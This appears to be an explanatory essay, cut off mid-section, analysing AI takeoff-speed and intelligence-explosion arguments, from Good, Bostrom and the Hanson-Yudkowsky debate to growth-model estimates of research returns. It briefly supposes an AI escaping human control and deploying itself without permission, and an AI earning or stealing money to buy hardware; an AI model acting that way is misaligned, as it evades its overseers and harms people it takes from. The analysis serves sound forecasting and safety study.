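# Takeoff in days or weeks, and a century of progress in a decade: what these scenarios assume

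## Three different things that takeoff claims measure

*Takeoff* is the transition from AI that roughly matches human ability to AI that far exceeds it. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could build a successor better than itself. Writers now call this process recursive self-improvement, in which AI does research that produces AI better at that research. If the process made AI ability grow very rapidly, the result would be what Good called an intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) that a faster takeoff leaves people less time to react to the first clear evidence of danger and makes it more likely that a single company or country pulls far ahead.

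Takeoff claims concern three quantities: the ability of AI systems, the pace of technology in general, and the size of physical industry. One recurring claim is that AI could go from human level to far beyond it in days or weeks. According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "fast" takeoff as one lasting minutes to days. Another recurring claim is that AI could deliver a century of technological progress in ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider this more likely than not if developers keep scaling AI up. They add that automated industry could then also expand explosively.

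**AI ability.** This is usually measured by *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A developer can double effective compute by using twice as many chips or by finding a training method that needs half as many. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, put its recent growth at about tenfold a year, with roughly a fourfold gain from more computing power and a threefold gain from better algorithms. In recent years, a thousandfold increase has produced a jump in ability the size of the one between OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, or between GPT-3 and GPT-4. "Ten years of AI progress in one year" would therefore mean that effective compute grows ten-billion-fold in twelve months, doubling about every eleven days, and that AI improves by a little over three such jumps.

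**The pace of technology.** Technological progress has no measure comparable to effective compute. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term broadly, to include engineering feats, scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances, and they take the period from 1925 to 2025 as their benchmark. If that century of progress had happened in the decade after 1925, people would have first walked on the moon in mid-1929, and the first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. Their claim is about the average across all fields. Mathematics and computer science would advance faster than average, and drug development and particle physics more slowly. They hold that the world could make a century of progress overall even if medicine stood still, so their claim does not imply a hundred years of new medicines.

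Some takeoff claims are about **the size of industry**, meaning factories, power plants and robots. The natural measure is how long physical output takes to double, which is currently a few decades. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses the US government's tables of what each industry buys from every other to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world* discusses the case for doubling every week. For comparison, robot production now doubles about every three years on average, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*.

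"Ten years of AI progress in one year" and "a century of technology in a decade" are easy to confuse because both describe a tenfold speed-up, but either could happen without the other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates the narrow abilities that help AI improve its own algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. AI could therefore become much better at shortening its own training runs while becoming barely more useful in a hospital or on a building site. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration confined to narrow abilities is the more likely kind in the near term.

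MacAskill and Moorhouse base their argument on the reverse case. They expect a century of progress in a decade even if AI never accelerates its own development and computing power stops growing in the near term, provided that AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. In their conservative scenario, the total research effort of AI systems grows about fivefold a year after it matches that of humans, down from at least 25-fold on the trends of early 2025. Technology still speeds up despite this slowdown in AI progress, because the human research workforce to which AI is being added grows by only about 4% a year. Industrial growth also requires robots that can do nearly all skilled manual work, since without them new designs could still have to wait for people to build the factories.

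### Steady doubling and shrinking doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when its doubling time stays constant. If industrial output doubled every year, ten doublings would multiply it by 1,024 in a decade. If it doubled every week, the same growth would take ten weeks. After 52 weekly doublings, an industry that started the year with a thousand robots would have about 4.5 billion billion. Output could therefore double weekly only for a short time, until some material, site or source of energy ran out.

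The same arithmetic applies to AI. Davidson and colleagues consider whether effective compute could ever double in a day, about a hundred times the recent pace, and present this as a theoretical maximum. They also estimate, with wide uncertainty, that better software alone could raise effective compute about a trillionfold before it reached physical limits. A trillionfold increase takes about forty doublings, so at one doubling a day, software would reach those limits in less than six weeks.

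Growth accelerates when the doubling time itself shrinks. Suppose the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, then three, then one and a half. These four doublings take 22.5 months, less time than a quantity that doubles every year needs to double twice. If the doubling time kept halving forever, infinitely many doublings would fit inside 24 months. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for this mathematical extreme, in which ability goes to infinity in finite time. Davidson and colleagues apply it to any feedback that makes AI progress very fast, and deliberately set no threshold. Growth can also slow down, with doublings that take twelve months, then eighteen, then twenty-seven. Which pattern AI research would follow depends on how much each improvement helps to find the next. Cunningham and colleagues call it *self-sustaining acceleration* when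 progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as people or chips.

Speed and acceleration are different things. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, progress is very fast but not accelerating. Each GPT-sized jump has needed a thousandfold increase in effective compute, so at that rate the jumps come about every three years. For them to come closer together, effective compute has to grow faster than exponentially. Davidson and colleagues also allow for a one-time speedup, in which replacing human researchers with AI makes progress several times faster and the pace then stays constant. They would still call that an intelligence explosion if the new pace were high enough.

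### Where the clock starts and stops

A claim that takeoff lasts a week, or three years, is meaningless until someone specifies which events mark its start and end. AI Impacts notes that the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous, and the choice of criteria can determine whether the claim is true. Davidson and colleagues remark that the language models of early 2025 were arguably already human-level by the standards of the older discussion. If takeoff started with those models, it has already lasted longer than a few days. If it starts only when AI can do every intellectual task a person can, a takeoff in days is still possible, though Davidson and colleagues think it very unlikely, partly because training a new model takes about three months.

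Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined takeoff in terms of economic growth. By his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. The key quantity is the ratio between successive doubling times. In an example from Davidson's report, the economy takes 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, which gives ratios of 3, 4 and 2. Davidson counts a ratio of 4 or more as fast and a ratio of 2 or less as slow. The four doublings of world output between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between about 2 and 3, and the five since then have all had ratios below 2. A ratio above 4 may have occurred around the agricultural revolution.

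The weakness of this test is that it can confuse how fast AI grows with how large a share of the economy it makes up. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a world in which AI develops gradually but is too small a part of the economy to show up in GDP until late. A reply to the post gives an example in which AI output substitutes perfectly for human output. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles within one year when AI goes from equalling human output to three times human output. Over the previous four years, AI rose from about 1% of human output to 100%, which almost doubled the total. Ordinary human growth supplies the rest of the doubling, so takeoff counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output. AI added only about 12% to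 the economy in the four years before that, so takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output grows at a constant rate in both cases.

Davidson prefers to measure AI's capabilities directly. He measures the time between when AI could readily take over a fifth of cognitive tasks and when it could readily take over all of them, weighting each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. Cognitive tasks include anything a person could in principle do remotely, as well as the brain's part in physical jobs. "Readily" means that the engineering and workflow changes would be profitable, and that an organisation could complete them within a year if it made them a priority. There must also be enough computing power to replace all the workers who do those tasks. Davidson admits that nobody can straightforwardly measure this quantity today; it is an output of his model.

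Davidson's 2023 post on the report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, gives probabilities for different takeoff lengths, assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100. Davidson describes these probabilities as still in flux and not robust.

| Takeoff shorter than | Tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI research only | Whole economy, with lower training needs |
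|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | about 10% | not given | not given |
| 1 year | about 25% | about 10% | about 40% |
| 3 years | about 50% | about 30% | about 70% |
| 10 years | about 80% | about 70% | about 90% |

The middle columns come from Davidson and rest on the same beliefs about AI. He expects AI to automate its own research before it automates the general economy, so by the time it can do 20% of all tasks, it is already speeding up AI research considerably. Counting from 20% of AI research therefore starts earlier, when progress is slower. The last column assumes that training such an AI takes about 100,000 times less computation than his median estimate, which raises the chance of a takeoff within a year from 25% to 40%. Davidson also estimates the time from AI that equals human professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks to AI that very significantly surpasses them. His best guess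 is under a year unless people choose to go slower. He thus gives both "about three years" and "less than a year" as answers, but for different intervals.

### Ability and its effects

All of those figures describe what AI could do. Davidson distinguishes this *capabilities takeoff* from *impact takeoff*, which concerns what AI actually does to the world. He expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them in about three years. Provided that AI reliably does what people intend, he expected its actual use to take about ten years to grow from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%. New technologies typically take decades to affect growth noticeably, and workers and organisations facing replacement will resist. Physical equipment also limits AI's impact. In the growth model behind his report, unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold while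 the stock of machines and buildings and the level of technology stay fixed.

AI's effects could instead arrive far more suddenly than its abilities if regulation kept it out of the economy until it was already superhuman and companies then deployed it all at once. Davidson thinks this is even more likely for AI that escapes human control, since it would no longer need permission. Economic statistics would also give late warning, because AI could have dangerous abilities well before they affected GDP.

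Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops that might drive the growth in ability itself. In the *software loop*, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods, and the resulting better AI improves them further, without needing more chips. The main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new model, though developers can make some improvements to a finished model much faster. In the *chip-technology loop*, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC and designs better chips, which developers use to train and run better AI. Manufacturers need many months to bring a new design into their factories and print a large stock of it. In the *chip-production loop*, AI and robots build more chip factories, each of which currently takes years to build. Davidson and his co-authors expect automation to reach the loops in that order, because software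 work is entirely virtual and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows, while chip production involves physical tasks, starting with mining the raw materials.

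## The original argument for a takeoff in days or weeks

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He argued that such a machine would design ever better successors, and concluded that people need never invent anything after the first one, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. He expected the first machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He declined to guess what principles later machines would use, because ultraintelligent machines would design them.

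Good's argument implies that machines would design ever better machines, but not how quickly. It would hold whether each new design took an hour or a decade. Good did suggest that the step beyond human level was small. Once someone could build a machine of ordinary human ability, he thought, doubling the cost might be enough to make it ultraintelligent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expected a single AI to become far more capable than anything else in existence within weeks or hours, rather than years or decades. He called this sudden rise "foom." He argued for this view in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson on a blog they both wrote for, and MIRI published the exchange in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

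Yudkowsky's reason was that earlier accelerations had left whatever was producing the improvements largely unchanged. Natural selection improved brains, but this did not make selection itself more effective. People then used their brains to improve technology, which did little to improve their brains. An AI that redesigned itself would also get better at making further improvements. He thought this process would either stall or keep speeding up, because steady growth would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

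That is mathematically correct, but runaway growth can take a long time. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes a year and each later doubling takes 5% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings would then take twenty years in total. The fortieth would still take about seven weeks, and forty doublings would exhaust the trillionfold improvement in software that Davidson and colleagues estimate is possible. For takeoff to last only days, doubling times have to shrink much faster or start out very short.

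In a later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky recast the dispute as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking a mind gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself. His main evidence was human evolution. Hominid brains grew several times larger over a few million years while natural selection kept favouring the growth, which suggested to him that returns had not fallen sharply. He also discussed how observers who owe their existence to this process might misjudge it, and he presented the size of the returns as an open problem. Even if he is right about evolution, it is better evidence that improvement can continue than that it would happen at any particular speed.

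### Bostrom's three ranges

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) defines the start and end of a takeoff and describes three possible lengths. The takeoff starts when a machine roughly matches a representative adult who has the information sources and tools available in a developed country. It ends when the machine reaches what Bostrom calls strong superintelligence, a level vastly above the combined intellect of humanity. Bostrom fixes both human baselines at about their 2014 level, so they do not rise during the takeoff.

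| Takeoff | Length | What people could do during it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | decades or centuries | test different policies, train experts, negotiate treaties |
| Moderate | months or years | apply existing institutions and security systems, with little time to build new ones |
| Fast | minutes, hours or days | rely on preparations they had already made |

Weeks fall in the gap between the fast and moderate ranges. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a popular introduction to the subject, uses the phrase "days or weeks" for a longer span of progress that starts below human level. It illustrates a moderate takeoff with the board game Go. In September 2015, no program had yet beaten a professional in a fair game, and in March 2016 one beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. This progress was fast, but it was limited to one game, and human engineers did most of the design work.

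Bostrom argued that a slow takeoff is improbable and that the transition will probably be "explosive", which in his scheme covers everything from minutes to years. He did not claim that it would probably take days. He conceded that neither a fast nor a moderate takeoff has any precedent. The Agricultural Revolution took centuries to millennia, and the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries.

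### The equation

Bostrom builds his case on one relation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. *Recalcitrance* is the amount of effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. Bostrom calls the expression merely qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its terms. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to a critic of the book, stresses that Bostrom offers his more detailed equations only as illustrations. Recalcitrance can rise and fall. A jigsaw puzzle, for example, starts easy because the corners and edges are simple to find, then gets harder, and becomes easy again when few pieces are left.

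Suppose a system does its own research and doubling its intelligence doubles its optimisation power. If recalcitrance stays constant, every doubling takes the same time. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, each doubling takes half as long as the last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) calls the assumption that recalcitrance falls this way surprising and says it needs justification.

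The argument assumes that recalcitrance, the effort needed to add one unit of intelligence, halves whenever intelligence doubles. Each doubling adds twice as many units as the one before, so under this assumption every doubling would take the same total effort. This means a given percentage improvement would never get harder. If recalcitrance were constant, each doubling would take twice as much effort as the last.

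### How a year can end in days

Suppose each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the first takes six months.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Ability afterwards, compared with the start | Time left in the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 months | 2 times | 6 months |
| 2nd | 3 months | 4 times | 3 months |
| 3rd | 6.5 weeks | 8 times | 6.5 weeks |
| 4th | 23 days | 16 times | 23 days |
| 5th | 11 days | 32 times | 11 days |
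| 6th | 6 days | 64 times | 6 days |
| 10th | 9 hours | 1,024 times | 9 hours |

The whole series ends within a year. The length of the takeoff depends on where one starts counting. It is twelve months, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale, from the start of the first doubling, but eleven days from the end of the fifth. Yudkowsky had already published a similar series in 1996, with doublings that took two years, one year, six months and so on.

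Bostrom's own illustration behaves in the same way. According to Thorstad, the first doubling takes 7.5 months, the system passes a thousand times its starting level just before 17.9 months, and the curve becomes infinite at month 18. These numbers fit a system that starts by contributing as much effort as its human developers, who could double its intelligence every 18 months by themselves. The system takes a little over 17 months to reach 32 times its starting level, then just over three weeks to reach a thousand times. If the takeoff is measured from an earlier point, when the system contributes only a tenth as much effort as its developers, the same equation gives a length of just over five years. Bostrom adds that the model would fail as the system approached the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner.

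For takeoff to last only days when the clock starts at human level, four conditions have to hold:

1. The system itself supplies most of the effort that improves it.
2. Improvement does not get much harder as the system gets better.
3. Spare hardware is already available, since nobody can build a chip factory in a week.
4. Changes to the system take effect without long training.

### Who supplies the effort

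Bostrom uses the term *crossover* for the point after which a system's own work drives most of its improvement. Hanson doubts that one project could pass this point and then improve faster than everyone else. He sees intelligence as the ability to do many mental tasks, using many separately developed parts, so there is no single place to improve it. A small project would need better versions of thousands of parts, while the rest of the world was also improving and trading such parts. In the AI-Foom debate, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool whose tools all help improve one another. He argued that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly.

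He objects to the idea of one project growing much faster than the world, but he leaves room for the world itself to speed up. Bostrom cites Hanson's estimates that the economy doubled about every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years among farmers, and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double about every two weeks.

Large language models are a poor fit for Hanson's picture of separately built parts, because a single training process gives them abilities in law, programming and chemistry at once. They better support his point about the rest of the world, since several companies train models with similar methods and learn from what the others publish and sell. An improvement at one company therefore soon spreads to the others.

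Paul Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) questions whether the crossover would be sudden. He argues that before anyone builds an AI that is great at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it. Developers will use the mediocre one, and they will have used even weaker ones before that. Progress would therefore speed up before AI reached human level, and the earlier systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

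People who expect a jump often compare humans with chimpanzees, whose brains are similar to ours but who have far less power over the world. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology. AI companies, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they are less likely to leave such a large gain unused.

Smooth progress can still become very fast. The halving series has no break, yet its tenth doubling takes nine hours. Christiano argues that AI would substantially affect the world before that point. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, suggests in its textbook that the economy might grow by 10–30% a year before accelerating further. Christiano's argument is therefore stronger against an explosion that surprises everyone than against a short final stage.

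### Whether improvement gets harder

Bostrom supports the assumption that each doubling takes the same effort by appealing to Moore's law, the historical doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. He supposes that, with software advances included, computing systems doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. Economists have found that each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. In medicine, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. AI systems that replaced human researchers would still face the harder problems that remain.

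The fall in chip research productivity weakens the argument less than it might seem to. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times over that period, so each doubling needed only about 14% more effort than the last. If every doubling of chip capacity also doubled the research effort available, each doubling would take a little over half as long as the one before. Diminishing returns stop the acceleration only when the effort needed for a doubling grows faster than the effort available, and modern estimates of r are meant to measure which grows faster.

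Thorstad's case therefore depends heavily on his further claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, and Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

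But whether growth looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic: every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Takeoff depends on how much useful AI research a system can do, which neither chess ratings nor transistor counts measure. Thorstad's evidence refutes Bostrom's use of Moore's law, but it does not show how quickly a system's research ability would grow.

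One slow step can also hold up the rest. If AI makes nine tenths of the work instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Experiments and chip supply are the main candidates for the slow step. Thorstad also warns against assuming that accelerating growth will continue. A 1960 model extrapolated the hyperbolic growth of the world population to infinity in 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

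### Spare hardware and unread text

A system could improve quickly if its developers had left easy gains unused. Bostrom suggested that once the system reached human level, they might be able to buy much more hardware or let it read a vast store of human writing it had not seen. He also pointed to the advantages of electronics. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor can run at about two billion cycles a second. This suggests that a machine could eventually go far beyond the human brain, but we can't infer from it how long that would take.

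In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of this chapter, one participant asked why a human-level AI that could read very fast would not already have read most of the internet. Developers would probably have used cheap hardware and available text on the way to human level, and both gains happen only once. Another participant replied that weaker systems might be unable to use these resources at all. That would require a sudden change in ability, which is what the argument is supposed to explain. That participant also suggested that a human-level AI could earn or steal money to buy more hardware. This would help a tiny project much more than one that already had a government's budget.

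The objection is stronger now than it was in 2014, because developers train their leading models on very large clusters of chips and on much of the text available online. A company that already uses all of its data centres' capacity cannot increase its hardware tenfold in a week. Even if it could, that would be only a little over three doublings of computing power.

### How soon changes take effect

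Bostrom was writing about digital minds, including computer emulations of human brains. He noted that people could edit and copy such minds, and that a billion copies might share everything they had learned during the previous hour. Developers can copy today's models easily, but they have no reliable way to make one much more capable by editing it directly. They usually train a new model, which takes about three months, or train a finished one further. The third doubling in the halving series takes only six and a half weeks, so from then on, most of the improvement would have to come from changes to finished models or from much shorter training runs.

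Yudkowsky compared takeoff to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The team built up a pile of material layer by layer. Chain reactions in the pile died out until one more layer made its activity double every two minutes. This partly answers Christiano, because a gradual change in the pile produced a sudden change in its behavior. But the speed also depended on the time between generations of neutrons, which was a fraction of a second. The corresponding time for AI models built by full training runs is months.

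*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a post on an effective altruism forum, objects that scientific and engineering projects take longer than hours or days. This is weak evidence about how long projects would take researchers who might think much faster than people. Training time is a stronger objection, because a model takes time to train however quickly its designers think.

Defenders answer that AI may find far more efficient designs. If a new method needed only a thousandth of the computation, a three-month training run would take about two hours. The chips the old method used would also become spare hardware, so one discovery could restore both conditions. Bostrom allowed for a similar case, in which the last key insight arrives when everything else is already in place. The human brain is some evidence that better methods exist, since people learn language from far less text than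 current models need.

Nobody has shown that an AI could find such a method soon after reaching human level, or that the method would work at full scale on the first try. Thorstad says that without further evidence, the single-insight scenario does little more than restate the hope behind the original claim. A participant in the reading group said that a late insight could transform almost any project, but that this rarely happens on a large scale.

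Some recent defenders accept that research has diminishing returns, assume that hardware stays fixed, and argue for a slower explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* compares how fast AI software improves with how fast the research effort behind it has to grow. It finds that software is probably improving faster, which in its model is enough for progress to accelerate. The first systems able to fully automate AI development could then produce far more advanced AI within months, even with fixed computing power, which would be a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale.

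## When AI that improves AI makes progress accelerate

Many technologies help improve themselves without their progress speeding up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which run the tools engineers use to design better chips. In AI research, better software lets the same chips do more research, but each further gain takes more work.

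The economist Charles Jones published a model in 1995 that economists now use to compare these effects. Applied to AI software, and leaving out a constant, its central equation is:

Rate of software improvement = (research labour)^λ × (software level)^(1 − β)

The *software level* is the amount of useful research that a given set of chips can do. It doubles when a new method halves the computing power each AI researcher needs, or when AI gets better at research by an equally useful amount.

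The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only about 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a team of fixed size always needs the same time to improve software by 10%. If β and λ are both 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the last.

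### The condition for acceleration

Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed.

1. When the software level doubles, the same chips do twice as much research. Research labour therefore grows in proportion to the software level.
2. Replacing research labour with the software level turns the right-hand side of the equation into (software level)^(1 + λ − β).
3. Dividing by the software level gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to (software level)^(λ − β).
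4. The growth rate rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, which means that the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. Growth is steady if r is exactly 1 and slows down if r is below 1.
5. Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long. Because β equals λ/r, this factor is 2^(λ(1/r − 1)).

The table applies this factor with λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes one month.

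| r | Each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in days | Time for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 30, 27, 24, 22, 19 | about 9 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 30, 22, 15, 11, 8 | about 3.4 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times as long | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 | about 2.7 months |

In practice, r would fall as software approached physical limits, so the endless series would break off somewhere.

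Bostrom's argument for a very fast takeoff relied on each doubling taking half as long as the last. In the equation, this happens only if λ is 1 and β is zero. With any finite r, doubling times shrink more slowly. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes one month, software would have to double about thirty times, a billionfold improvement, before a doubling took less than a day. If r is 2, it would have to double about ten times.

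The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, and both r and λ affect how strongly it does. If r is 1.2 but λ is 0.5, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes about 18 months in total instead of nine.

Forethought illustrates the threshold with imaginary AIs that each write one research paper a month. Each time software doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AIs. In one version, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last (2, then 6, then 18), so the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months. In the other, each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and so on, and even an endless series of them would fit into eight months. Research gets harder in both versions, but r is about 0.63 in the first and 1.7 in the second.

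### How researchers estimate r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over their work, from what human researchers have achieved. If research effort grows at a steady percentage rate, the equation implies that software eventually grows at r times that rate, so dividing software's growth rate by that of research effort gives r. Effort here adds up over time, so 200 people working for a year count for twice as much as 100.

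*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a given result falls, and finds that efficiency doubles about 1.33 times a year. The number of research staff at leading AI companies doubles about 1.24 times a year. The ratio of these two rates is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52.

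Most earlier estimates come from Epoch AI. Its researchers measured how quickly algorithms became more efficient in several fields and used the number of people working in each field as a measure of research effort. In image recognition, efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The table combines figures that Forethought and Tadepalli report.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
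|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, earlier Epoch estimate | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Image recognition, later Epoch estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Reinforcement learning from less data | 1.6 | not given |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | not given |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Language models are also the most relevant field, since automated researchers would most likely be built on them, but the estimate for them has the same weaknesses as the others.

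The number of researchers is a crude measure of effort because their average ability may have changed as a field grew. Most of the data also concern the compute needed to train a model, but the loop with fixed chips depends partly on the compute needed to run one. Forethought argues that efficiency data miss much of the progress because AI has become more valuable mainly by learning to do new things. Counting those gains would raise r.

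Another correction, in the opposite direction, accounts for experiments. Human researchers had more and more computing power to test their ideas over the period these data cover, so some of the progress credited to people may be due to chips. In a separate paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden adjusted for both missing capabilities and limited computing power and estimated 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, report that Eth and Davidson consider 0.5 to 2 reasonable after allowing for experiments. They put the chance that the software loop alone produces acceleration at about 50%, leaving aside anything people do to slow it down, and call their paper a rough research note.

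Another problem is that some improvements work much better in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depended on scale, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 from the rest. If only progress that doesn't depend on scale were possible once the number of chips stopped growing, r would be about 0.1 at recent rates of hiring, and the loop would fade almost immediately.

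This is an extreme reading. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods suited to large training runs because their training runs kept getting larger. An AI with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for methods that use those chips better. Nobody knows how many such methods exist, and data from a period when the number of chips was growing rapidly cannot settle the question.

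### Why full automation is neither sufficient nor necessary

Diminishing returns to research could prevent an intelligence explosion, although I. J. Good thought that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one. When AI replaces human researchers, research labour could rise enormously, because a company could run far more AI researchers than it could hire people. Forethought guesses that the time software takes to double might fall from about six months to one or two. That speed-up happens once, and whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on r.

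If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. Progress would be extremely fast that year, even though each doubling would take longer than the last. We therefore can't infer much from the initial jump about whether progress will keep accelerating.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model that includes a delay between an improvement and its use in further research. The model's reproduction number compares how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder that research has become. When this number is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one generation of AI to the next. Adding money or researchers speeds up progress but, in Burtsev's simplest model, leaves the number unchanged. AI can cross the threshold while progress still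 looks ordinary. A steep benchmark curve is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that self-improvement sustains itself.

The delay also limits the speed, because an improvement's effect can multiply only about once per development cycle, however fast the research is. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and each cycle lasts three months, the effect takes at least five months to double.

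Burtsev also considers several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.4 from improvements at the other. Neither would accelerate alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. The whole field could therefore accelerate even if Hanson is right that one project would struggle to pull away from the rest.

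Acceleration does not require full automation either, at least in Tadepalli's model. He objects to treating research labour as a single quantity, because this implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He instead divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. For progress to accelerate, AI must improve fast enough in two ways:

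- It must take over more tasks, since otherwise the tasks left to people hold up the rest.
- It must do more work per chip, since otherwise a fixed stock of chips is merely spread over more tasks.

Each kind of improvement has its own r, and the lower one decides the outcome. For work per chip, the central estimate is the 1.07 above. To estimate how quickly AI takes over tasks, Tadepalli uses the *time horizon* measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling removes about 60% of the work that still needs people. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to better software and gets an r of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

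Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak to support such an estimate. The result depends mostly on how fast AI becomes more efficient to run. Progress accelerated in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

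The large estimated return on new tasks is less certain than its central value suggests. It depends on the assumptions that a task's length fully measures its difficulty and that METR's software and research tasks represent AI research as a whole. Choosing a promising research direction may stay difficult for AI even when it can finish very long programming jobs. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

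### Adding up the feedback paths

Estimates of r usually assume that research labour grows in proportion to software. Cunningham and colleagues use a more general test without this assumption. They trace every path by which better algorithms lead to faster algorithmic progress and measure the strength of each step as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. If 1% better algorithms make AI 2% more capable, and 1% more capable AI makes algorithmic progress 0.3% faster, the strength of the whole path is the product, 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

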